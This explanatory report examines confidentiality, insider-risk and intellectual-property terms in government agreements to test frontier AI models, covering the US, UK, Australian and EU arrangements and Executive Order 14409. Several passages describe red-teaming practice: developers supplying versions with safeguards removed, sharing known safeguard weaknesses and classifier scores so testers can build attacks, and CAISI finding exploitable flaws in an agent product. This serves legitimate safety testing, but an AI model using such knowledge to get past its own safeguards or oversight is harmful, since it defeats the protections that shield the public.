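# Confidentiality, insider-risk and intellectual property terms in government agreements to test AI models

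## What changes hands when a government tests a company's AI model?

An evaluation agreement lets a government body or its contractor (the evaluator) test a company's AI model, often before the public can use it. The evaluator wants to know whether the model could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological or chemical weapon, and the company (the developer) wants to hear about weaknesses while it can still fix them. Anthropic and OpenAI made the first such agreements with the US government in August 2024, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements, the government had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding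 Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

To test a company's AI model, a government evaluator needs to see things the developer would otherwise keep secret, and the evaluator usually has secrets of its own to protect. Terms on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property govern what each side may do with what it receives. Most of the agreements are unpublished, but the parties have described some of what they shared, and those descriptions are the best available guide to what the terms have to cover.

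### The evaluators

The main civilian evaluator in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office inside NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory. It negotiates voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The office started as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025 (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). Its name changed again after a presidential order of September 2026 required agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), and NIST's page is now headed *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The agreements of May 2026 use the older name, CAISI.

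The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and defends sensitive US government networks. Since June 2026, its director has decided which models count as "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking abilities exceed a classified threshold. The NSA is also a customer for AI. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

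Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government's science and technology department. It tests models to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers secure their systems, according to its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. AISI depends on developers' consent. Anthropic had given it early access to several models but kept a later one, Mythos 5.1, out of British pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

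The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act and, unlike AISI and CAISI, has legal powers to demand access. An EU code of practice also calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code does not specify what "appropriate" means in practice.

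### Levels of access

A model consists mainly of its weights, often many billions of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model without the developer. Some developers publish their model's weights, which makes it an "open-weight" model. The companies whose models matter most to these agreements generally do not publish them, but an evaluator can learn a good deal about a model without a copy of its weights.

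In the arrangement that exposes the least, the evaluator sends ordinary queries and reads the answers while the model stays on the developer's servers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this black-box access and describes it as typical of most current third-party evaluations. The evaluator learns what the model can do and can infer from the request to test it that a release is probably coming. A leak could spoil the launch or tip off a competitor. Black-box access also provides limited evidence, because queries can cover only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and when a model refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, the evaluator can't tell from the refusal whether it could.

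Developers therefore often supply a version with reduced safeguards. A commercial model is trained to refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers usually screen its inputs and outputs. A "helpful-only" version lacks the refusal training. NIST reported that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave AISI helpful-only models, switched off selected protections and disabled the system that bans abusive accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave CAISI and AISI a range of versions, from unprotected to fully protected, so that testers could develop an attack on a less protected version and then refine it against more protected ones.

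With a helpful-only version, the possible loss is more than commercial. Someone who steals a login gets a working model without its safeguards, and Charnock and colleagues raise the case of a malicious evaluator who uses such a model to mount a cyberattack. They still class this as black-box access because the tester can't see the model's internals, so the label is a poor guide to how dangerous the access is.

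Internal documents expose more of the developer's methods. OpenAI showed AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. Anthropic shared the architecture of its safeguards, their known weaknesses, and content rules detailed enough to list specific prohibited requests. It also showed testers its classifiers' scores. Anthropic says this information spares testers from "searching blindly for weaknesses", but it would help a thief just as much. Other documents are commercially valuable. A breakdown of the training data, with the rules for selecting and filtering it, is close to a recipe that a rival could follow without taking the model.

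Documents are also hard to keep confidential because people remember what they read. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work with several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A developer can reduce this risk by disclosing less. OpenAI once assured METR, a non-governmental evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, instead of sharing those results. This protects the developer well, but the evaluator has to trust the assurance.

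Sharing a copy of the model's weights exposes a developer more than sharing anything else. After a leak, the developer can close an account or rewrite a filter, but it cannot recall a copy of the weights, and whoever has one can retrain the model to drop its refusals. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic listed weights among the things it gave to CAISI or AISI in 2025. It is less clear whether developers supply weights for testing on secret government networks. NIST says that the 2026 agreements "support testing in classified environments", and Defense One notes that "access" could mean using a company-run service or installing a version of the model inside a government system. A network cut off from the developer's servers can run a model only if it holds a copy of the weights. Some classified testing therefore probably puts weights on machines outside the developer's sole control, though no published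 document confirms this.

An evaluator can inspect a model's internals without receiving a copy of it. The developer can let the evaluator read the model's internal calculations, and even retrain it, through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, or can invite the evaluator on site. This is safer than handing over a copy, but a tester who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word may still be able to work out details of its size and design.

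The term "white-box access" has more than one meaning. Charnock and colleagues use it for full access to a model's internal workings, which an evaluator can have through an interface. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for possession of the trained weights and the training data. An agreement that promised "white-box access" without further detail would leave open whether a copy of the model leaves the developer's premises.

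Longer access allows better tests, but it also means evaluators hold passwords and documents for longer. The EU code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, whereas outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### What the evaluator has to protect

The first thing an evaluator needs to keep secret is the test itself. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to answer them, or could do so by accident if records of the test ended up in later training data. The score would then be a poor measure of the model's real abilities. An evaluator that uses the developer's servers has to send the questions there, so it has its own reasons to want limits on what the developer records and keeps. A separate NIST testing platform also depends on such material because it grades models on data exclusive to the platform, according to *NIST unveils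 new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

Government testers also bring knowledge of threats. Anthropic says they have expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and how attackers plan. A well-chosen question about a weapon reveals something about which steps officials think are difficult, and that information can spread. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, on a classifier to detect nuclear misuse. It said in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that it would share the approach with an industry body so that other developers could copy it.

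Some of the government's information is classified. In the United States, this means that an official with legal authority has determined that its unauthorised release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and a reader needs both a security clearance and a work-related need to know. The Confidential level is distinct from a company's confidential information, which the company chooses to keep private, protects mainly through contracts and trade secret law, and may publish whenever it likes. Classified information stays classified until the government decides otherwise. A developer and an evaluator cannot lift the restriction by agreement, and leaking the information can be a crime whatever their contract says.

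The developer may thus be unable to read a report on its own product. The NSA measures models' hacking abilities with a classified process and tells developers the results only "as appropriate". Breaking Defense (2026) reported a complaint from Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, that the agency labels models through a benchmark "you can't see or contest". Publishing the benchmark would show adversaries what the NSA looks for, but a company cannot correct a mistake in a test it is not allowed to see.

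Testing also produces secrets that neither side had at the start. In July 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of the report. Until then, the report described a working attack on a product already in public use.

Information may also pass beyond the body that signed the agreement, so a developer needs to know how many other government offices could receive it. Experts from other US agencies may join CAISI's evaluations through the TRAINS Taskforce. In 2024 the US institute planned to give Anthropic and OpenAI its feedback in close collaboration with its British counterpart. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that the NSA's British counterparts have said they have access to Anthropic's Mythos model through AISI. In November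 2026 an Associated Press story, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), disclosed that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

### The instruments and the terms

Four kinds of legal instrument can carry the rules.

- A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a written statement of what the parties intend to do, often with an express statement that it does not bind them in law. The 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI took this form.
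- A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract in which the recipient of information promises not to reveal it and, usually, to use it only for a stated purpose.
- A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is a contract for joint research between a US federal laboratory and an outside party. By statute the laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and intellectual property, but no money.
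- A statute applies whether or not anyone has signed anything, and the parties generally cannot bargain it away.

These can overlap in a single evaluation, which might run under a memorandum of understanding for the general plan and a non-disclosure agreement for the documents, with trade secret law as further protection. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The requirement to take reasonable steps gives developers a strong reason to insist on written terms, because a company that shows its methods to people who haven't agreed to keep them secret may lose trade secret protection altogether.

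Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for "confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements" but doesn't define any of them. A hypothetical leak shows how the main ones differ. Suppose an engineer at a government contractor copies a developer's list of known weaknesses in its safeguards, takes a job with a rival developer, and uses the list to build a better filter there.

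Confidentiality terms set who may see the list and whom they may tell. They make the engineer's conduct a breach and may give the developer someone to sue, but by then the rival has read the list. Insider risk is the danger that someone with authorised access will leak, steal, misuse or carelessly expose what they can reach. Terms on insider risk apply before a leak happens. They can require background checks, accounts that open only the files a job needs and expire when it ends, and a log of every file opened. Charnock and colleagues list measures like these and note that other industries already use them. These controls might have kept the list from the engineer, or the log might have exposed the copying the same day.

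Intellectual property terms determine who owns what each side brought to the work, called background IP, and who owns what comes out of it. Use restrictions limit what a recipient may do with information, as distinct from whom it may tell. Suppose the engineer never leaves, and builds the filter for the government. Nobody has told an outsider anything and every login was authorised, so rules against disclosure and theft may not apply. Whether the developer can object depends on the ownership and use terms. This matters to developers in practice because the NSA decides which models are covered and, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One, has also been trying out a version of Mythos to see how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

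## Which agreements exist, and how much of them can the public read?

Governments usually announce that they will test a company's models but don't publish the agreement. The table lists the arrangements in the United States, Britain and Australia that are known from announcements, published texts or court records. The last column shows which terms on confidentiality, insider risk or intellectual property (IP) appear in each. "None" means the text is public and contains no such terms. "Unknown" means the text is unpublished and no public account describes such terms.

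| Date | Parties | Instrument | Binding? | Text public? | Confidentiality, insider-risk or IP terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From November 2023 | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) with Google DeepMind, later also Anthropic and OpenAI | Testing partnerships, form not stated | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| August 2024 | US AI Safety Institute with Anthropic and with OpenAI | One memorandum of understanding each | Voluntary, by a press account | No | Unknown |
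| February 2025 | UK government and Anthropic | Memorandum of understanding | No | Yes | None |
| July 2025 | UK government and OpenAI | Memorandum of understanding | No | Yes | None |
| December 2025 | UK government and Google | Memorandum of understanding, 36 months | No | Yes | None, apart from a clause on personal data |
| December 2025 | AISI and Google DeepMind | Research memorandum | Unknown | No | Unknown |
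| April 2026 | Australian government and Anthropic | Memorandum of understanding | No | Yes | None |
| By May 2026 | CAISI and its earlier partners, presumably Anthropic and OpenAI | Renegotiated agreements | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| May 2026 | CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | "Agreements", form not stated | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| June 2026 | US president, instructing federal agencies | Executive Order 14409 | Directs agencies, voluntary for developers | Yes | Names all three, defines none |
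| June to September 2026 | US government to AI developers | 28 emails and letters naming trusted partners | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| July 2026 | US government and participating developers | Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models | Voluntary | No | Some security and insider-risk terms, by press reports |

The public can read four agreements, all of which are non-binding statements of intent. They deal mostly with public services, research and economic growth, and each includes at most a few sentences about testing. The agreements under which evaluators receive unreleased models remain private.

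### The US agreements of 2024 and 2026

NIST described the August 2024 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI as a framework for its AI Safety Institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies also planned joint research on measuring models' capabilities and risks, and on reducing those risks. NIST's description covers the purpose of the agreements but not what each side promised to keep secret.

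The evidence that these memoranda were voluntary is limited but consistent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* contrasted them with SB-1047, a California bill that would have penalised violations. The name "memorandum of understanding" also suggests they were voluntary, but it isn't conclusive, because parties sometimes include a binding confidentiality clause in an otherwise non-binding memorandum.

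The 2024 agreements were made under the Biden administration, and NIST (2024) traced the institute to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. When the institute's successor, CAISI, announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, NIST said they "build on previously announced partnerships, which have been renegotiated" to reflect directives from the Commerce Secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. NIST didn't name the earlier partners, though they are most likely Anthropic and OpenAI. It also didn't say when the renegotiation took place or which terms changed. The public therefore can't tell whether those two companies' secrets have more or less protection than in 2024, or whether all five companies have the same terms.

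The May 2026 announcement also does not use the word "memorandum". It refers only to "agreements", which could be more memoranda, binding research contracts or some of each. NIST says the agreements are flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI. It has not described their structure, but one way to draft such an agreement is to put the general promises in a main text and the details of each test in annexes that the parties can replace. The agreements allow classified testing and evaluators from other agencies, so they presumably contain some rules on who may take part.

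### The British and Australian memoranda

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which AISI belongs to, has published its memoranda with three developers in full.

The earliest is the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), which has three sections. The first sets out shared hopes for AI, and the third lists possible projects, such as help for start-ups and secure supply chains. Testing comes up only at the end of the second, where the parties say that, through Anthropic's partnership with AISI, they will "continue their research collaboration" on what AI systems can do and how they might threaten security, and will try to reduce those dangers. The word "continue" implies an earlier arrangement between AISI and Anthropic, which the memorandum neither replaces nor describes. No clause gives AISI access to a model.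 The closest thing to a confidentiality term is the government's commitment to prioritise "privacy preservation" for citizens who use AI tools to reach public services.

The fourth and last section of the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is headed "technical information exchange". In it, OpenAI and the government agree to improve their understanding of capabilities and security risks, which "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI. The memorandum contains no rules on who may see the information or what they may do with it, although such a programme would need them. The word "may" also means that the parties never have to start the programme.

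The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is more formal. It names the Secretary of State and Google LLC as the legal parties and runs for 36 months from the last signature. In the third section, Google DeepMind promises to exchange more technical information with AISI, including signs that AI progress is speeding up, and to provide "priority technical access to its frontier models". This is the only promise of model access in the four published memoranda, and the document doesn't define its terms. "Priority" could mean ahead of customers, ahead of other evaluators, or simply soon, and "technical access" could mean anything from sending queries to inspecting the model's internals. The clause doesn't mention release dates, so Google DeepMind could keep this promise by giving access after a launch.

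The DeepMind memorandum has longer general terms than the other two, and most of them concern government purchasing. Taking part will neither help nor harm Google in future competitions for contracts, the parties do not intend to create conflicts of interest, and neither side takes on a financial commitment. The last paragraph requires the parties to handle any shared data in line with privacy law, including the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, and to have a data-sharing agreement before they process personal data between them. It is the only clause in the four published memoranda that sets rules for handling what the other side hands over. It protects people whose details might appear in a dataset, but it does nothing for a list of weaknesses in a model's safeguards or a set of secret test questions, since these would usually contain no personal data. The memorandum has no term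 on trade secrets, who owns the findings, who may publish them or how AISI vets its staff.

All three British memoranda are expressly voluntary and not legally binding. They are also "without prejudice" to binding agreements, so they do not affect any contract between the same parties. A developer that gives AISI a model without its safeguards has good reason to want such a contract, but the memoranda do not show whether any exists.

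On the day the government published the DeepMind memorandum, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Google DeepMind also announced a separate one for research. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes shared access to data and ideas, joint publications and dedicated work between the two teams. The company's announcement, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), also includes models, listing access to "our proprietary models, data and ideas". Both announcements name two research subjects, the monitoring of a model's written reasoning and the effects of AI on the economy. The company adds a third, models that follow instructions correctly and still harm the user's wellbeing. Neither announcement reproduces the memorandum. This omission matters because organisations that pool proprietary data and write papers together need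 to settle who owns the results and who can hold back a publication. Of the British memoranda with developers, this one is the most likely to have intellectual property terms.

Australia's memorandum promises the least about testing. The Australian Government (2026) and Anthropic list "technical exchanges and collaborations" with safety institutions, including Australia's AI Safety Institute, to build a shared understanding of new capabilities and risks, but do not mention access to models before or after release. Other clauses cover data centres, energy, start-ups and worker training. The parties state that the document is not intended to have legal effect and that they may make separate arrangements for specific areas of collaboration. Any terms for the Australian institute to test unreleased Anthropic models would probably be in one of those arrangements.

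### The wording of Executive Order 14409

The United States has published no agreement with a developer, but Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, lists what the terms of one kind of agreement should cover. Section 3 directed the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) to design a voluntary framework with AI developers within 60 days. Paragraph (b)(ii) of that section, as printed in the Federal Register, would let developers give the federal government early access to covered frontier models. It makes that access conditional on "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements".

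The list contains "and" twice, so it can be read two ways. It may name six subjects: confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual-property protection, use and nondisclosure. Or it may name four, ending with intellectual property, and call for rules on protection, use and nondisclosure in each. The six-part reading makes better sense, since it is hard to see what an "insider-risk use requirement" would be. The difference matters most for "use". As a separate subject, it would call for limits on what agencies do with the model itself, such as whether the NSA may run it against a foreign network during testing. If "use" refers only to intellectual property, an agency could argue that merely running a model the developer supplied falls outside the limit. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* included "use" when it repeated the list, while Axios' *White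 House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* left it out.

Confidentiality and nondisclosure largely overlap, though drafters might use "confidentiality" for how a recipient stores and labels information and "nondisclosure" for the promise not to pass it on. The order does not make this distinction or specify whose secrets the terms protect. The requirements are conditions on the government's access, so they most naturally protect the developer, but the framework could also forbid developers to reveal how the government tests models.

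The order sets no minimum for cybersecurity or for controls on insider risk. It doesn't require background checks or access logs, or cap the number of staff. On intellectual property, it leaves open who owns the test results and whether an agency may keep anything after the test. The word "appropriate" qualifies the whole list, and the order doesn't name anyone to judge what is appropriate. For the most valuable items, model weights and trade secrets, a legal analysis on Mondaq likewise notes that safeguards are left to the implementation process.

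Before the list, the order leaves "access" undefined, so the word could mean queries to the developer's servers or a copy of the weights on a government machine. It also gives the recipient as "the Federal Government" without naming an agency, so a framework could satisfy the order and still let any department that wanted the model have it.

Other recipients get access under parts of the order that mention no protections. Paragraph (b)(iii) lets the developer and the government choose "trusted partners", organisations that receive a covered model early to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Section 2 tells Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals and community banks obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Unless the framework covers these recipients, developers have to protect themselves through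 their own contracts with them, because under section 5 the order creates no rights that a party could assert against the government in court.

Access may last "for a period of up to 30 days" before the date when developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists correctly described this as 30 days before the first release to trusted partners, but Breaking Defense described it as 30 days before public release, and many other reports said much the same. The word "other" implies that the government is also a trusted partner and gets access first, followed by the chosen organisations and then the public.

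Suppose a developer plans to give its trusted partners a model on 1 October and release it to the public on 15 November. The government's access could begin on 1 September, 75 days before the public release. The order does not limit the gap between the partners' access and the public's. During that gap the model is still a commercial secret, but companies and other bodies have access to it as well as the government, and the protections listed in paragraph (b)(ii) do not clearly cover those companies and bodies.

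"Up to" makes 30 days a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would be within the order's terms. Because the 30 days are counted back from the planned launch date, a delay could leave the model with the government for longer, unless the framework specifies when access ends. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), from the lawsuit over the framework, describes the window as one of "exclusive access" for the government, but the word "exclusive" does not appear in the order. A developer that had privately shown the model to a customer or an independent tester would not obviously have broken the order's terms.

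### From 90 days to 30

Trump was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May 2026 but called off the signing hours beforehand. The draft leaked, and Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed it in full. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to trusted partners. Its list of protections was word for word the same as the one Trump signed twelve days later.

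The accounts of why he held back concern other matters. Gizmodo relayed a Politico report that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had warned him the night before that a review could slow American companies, help China and become compulsory. Other reports said he held back because several chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony. Trump told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it."

The lobbying firm BGR compared the two versions and found two notable differences. The order cut the period from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had pushed for 14, and it put the Commerce Secretary in the line of consultation above the director of NIST. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, judged the order otherwise "substantially the same as the earlier drafts".

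The companies' known objections concerned how long the government would hold their models and whether the scheme would stay voluntary. Nothing in the two texts suggests that anyone reopened the wording on confidentiality or intellectual property. Developers may have been satisfied with it, or they may have expected to settle its meaning later, in private negotiations over the framework. At least one intermediate version remains secret. Government records in the lawsuit mention a seven-page draft order dated 24 May, with discussion of legal authorities between the Office of the National Cyber Director (the White House's cybersecurity policy office) and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.

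### The framework of August 2026

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. In July the National Cyber Director's office reportedly sent a draft framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the three companies submitted joint edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *White House Moves Toward Voluntary AI Model Review Framework* (2026). Three competitors therefore helped write rules that protect their own secrets and may also apply to rivals who were not consulted at that stage. A White House official told Axios that the administration was dealing with "many more" companies, but Axios named only these three as having commented on the draft before the deadline.

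On 3 August the same official said that the framework had been completed on time. The next day White House staff went through it with a wider group. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* also lists Google among the companies that know the details. Companies that were not invited received no official information about the framework.

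Forlini called the document a "current draft" and could not establish whether it was final. A record that surfaced later supports the White House's account. On 30 October the government gave Protect Democracy, the group suing for the framework, a Vaughn index, which describes each record an agency withholds and the legal ground for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the index includes a seven-page Word document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026. The date doesn't rule out later revisions. The length suggests that the framework is a general outline, since seven pages leave little room for detailed terms on six subjects and rules for designating models and choosing partners. Any detailed terms are more likely to be in separate agreements with each developer.

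The framework's contents are known mostly from unnamed people who attended the 4 August meetings, or heard about them, and spoke to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies only to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. It defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and "national security risk", but does not clearly define either term. Under the order, the NSA's director instead decides which models are covered by measuring their hacking ability against a classified threshold. The reports do not explain how the two tests fit together. The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models once they are released.

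Axios reported three security measures for the 30-day review. Employees would have limited access to the models, the models would be kept in high-security environments, and detailed logs would record who had access. Limits and logs are typical controls on insider risk, and secure storage also helps with cybersecurity. "Employees" probably means government staff, but Axios did not specify, and a rule limiting the developer's own staff would be a very different burden. It is also unclear whose environments would hold the models. If they are the government's, developers would have to hand over weights, the riskiest kind of access for them, whereas if they are the developer's, the government would be asking companies to improve their own security as part of the review.

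Other reported details affect how much a developer has at stake. Officials from several parts of the administration will take part in the review, so the confidentiality terms have to bind more people than if a single office ran it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. A leak would then expose a product that was about to launch anyway, and evaluators would test something close to what customers will get.

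None of these reports describes terms on ownership, on what agencies may do with a model beyond testing it, or on what either side may publish. They also don't settle whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. When Axios asked, the European Union declined to comment and the British government did not reply. If foreign governments cannot be trusted partners, AISI might have to negotiate its own access to the same models under separate terms.

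The White House has not published the framework. The order does not require publication, and it classifies only the process for measuring models' hacking abilities. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," the White House official told Axios in August. More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked for the text in a letter that Semafor obtained, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found it still unpublished on 10 September. A few days later the government released 132 pages of related records to Protect Democracy. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reviewed them and found nearly everything of interest blacked out, apart from the names of two White House technology officials who took part in the discussions. In the October index the government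 withheld the framework in full. No leaked copy has become public, although the press published the text of the draft order within days.

The same index lists 28 records, most of them emails to AI developers, that identify trusted partners cleared to receive a covered model before release. Bot Mutiny dates them from 25 June to 17 September. The earliest date fits Protect Democracy's account of late June, when OpenAI agreed, at the government's request and without any public order, to limit new models to government-vetted partners. Officials were thus approving recipients of unreleased models, under unpublished terms, about five weeks before the date on the framework.

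## What do the confidentiality terms require?

A confidentiality clause sets out which information a recipient must keep secret, whom the recipient may tell, how long the duty lasts and what happens to copies afterwards. None of the four published memoranda with AI developers contains one. The closest US guides to the terms of the unpublished testing agreements concern CRADAs, which are joint research contracts between federal laboratories and outside parties. A statute sets confidentiality rules for all CRADAs, and NIST has explained some of the terms it uses in those for its AI consortium. The testing agreements may differ, since NIST's CRADAs govern a research consortium rather than the testing of unreleased models.

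### The consortium and the CRADA statute

NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023 to bring companies, universities and other organisations into its research on measuring AI systems. It renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in May 2026 and sent existing members amendments to their CRADAs, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*. The amended contract gives members a fixed public description of the work, which includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". A developer that wants CAISI to test its product therefore needs a separate agreement.

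That agreement could be a CRADA. NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018) is a template for a contract with a single company. It allows exceptions and changes to the standard terms, so a reader couldn't tell from the template alone what a particular developer had agreed to. CAISI has signed at least one CRADA, with a software non-profit called OpenMined, but no public document shows that its agreements with developers take this form. The statute defines a CRADA broadly, as "any agreement" in which a federal laboratory and an outside party both contribute resources to specified research, apart from procurement contracts and certain funding agreements. A lawyer could argue that a testing agreement fits this definition whatever its title, though NIST might reply that it had signed under a different legal power.

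The confidentiality rules are in section 3710a(c)(7) of Title 15 of the US Code, the current text of which, in GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 3710a*, has two parts. Subparagraph (A) forbids disclosure of trade secrets, and of privileged or confidential commercial or financial information, that the laboratory obtained from the outside partner. Congress took this definition of protected information from the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for business secrets. The ban has no expiry date and leaves the laboratory no discretion.

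Subparagraph (B) covers research results that would count as trade secrets or confidential business information if a company had supplied them. The laboratory's director may protect these results for up to five years after their development, including by exempting them from freedom-of-information requests. If CAISI measured a model's abilities on 1 March 2026, the protection could last until 1 March 2031. The director doesn't have to grant this protection, so a developer that wants it needs a promise in the contract that the director will do so.

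Since Congress amended the statute in 2021, an agency can authorise protection for up to 30 years in total. It must first decide that the nature of the information, "including nuclear technology", could reasonably require a longer period to reach commercialisation. A new method of filtering dangerous requests might qualify, but a list of ways around a filter probably wouldn't, because nobody plans to sell it.

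These rules leave several questions to the contract. They restrict disclosure but not use. They protect the partner's secrets but not the government's test questions, which the developer could share with anyone unless it had agreed not to. Subparagraph (A) doesn't specify which recipients the ban covers. Read literally, it could stop NIST from showing a developer's document to another agency, while a looser reading would treat the whole federal government as one recipient.

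### What counts as confidential

A clause can define confidential information by its content, by its label or by both. A definition by content names categories, such as model weights, safeguard designs and launch plans. A definition by label covers only what the owner has marked as confidential. Contracts that rely on labels commonly let the owner confirm in writing that spoken information is confidential within a set time, often 30 days. Labels help the recipient's staff see which files need care, but a developer that forgets to label a document may lose protection for it.

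Confidentiality labels don't suit much of the information exchanged in a model test. A developer can mark a design document but not a conversation with a model, and a single evaluation may produce thousands of answers, any of which could reveal an unannounced ability. An agreement can avoid this problem by treating the model's existence, its outputs and everything on the test account as confidential without a label. The CRADA statute doesn't require marking either, because it protects information according to its nature.

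Information that a developer shares before a confidentiality agreement takes effect may also be unprotected. NIST tells organisations applying to join the consortium not to include proprietary information in their letters of interest, and warns that it will not treat anything in them as proprietary. A developer that needs to describe an unreleased model while negotiating a test would want a short nondisclosure agreement first.

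Most clauses then exempt information that was already public or that the recipient already knew, lawfully received from someone else or developed independently. Without these exceptions, a company could stop the recipient from discussing common knowledge by including it in a confidential document. Each exception covers only the information that meets its terms. If a newspaper reports that a developer will launch a model in June, an evaluator may discuss the launch date but not the model's test scores.

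Independent development causes the most difficulty for an evaluator that tests several companies' models. Its staff might read one developer's account of a weakness and find the same weakness in a rival's model a month later. It may then be unclear whether they found it through their own tests or because they already knew where to look. Dated test records and separate teams for the two companies would help to show which, though an office with few specialists may not have enough staff for separate teams.

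Information stays confidential even when an evaluator is legally compelled to disclose it. A public body can't promise to defy a court order to produce a document, so the clause usually lets the evaluator hand over what the order covers, and nothing more, after warning the developer so that it can object.

### Who may receive the information

A typical clause allows the receiving organisation to share information only with employees and contractors who need it for the agreed purpose and have accepted equivalent confidentiality duties. The organisation usually remains responsible for their mistakes.

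NIST applies a stricter rule to members of its consortium. Each person who takes part through an organisation must be named in that organisation's CRADA, including temporary helpers and people who assist with the research but never deal with NIST. New team members must wait until NIST returns a signed amendment naming them. A similar rule for evaluators would let a developer see exactly who could read its documents, but the evaluator would have to wait whenever it needed another specialist.

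#### Other agencies and contractors

Whether another agency needs the developer's consent to see confidential information depends on how the agreement names the recipient. If it names CAISI, the NSA is an outsider and needs consent, whereas naming the United States government makes every federal agency an insider. Executive Order 14409 takes the broader approach. Under the order, the NSA's director decides whether a model is covered, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the Department of War.

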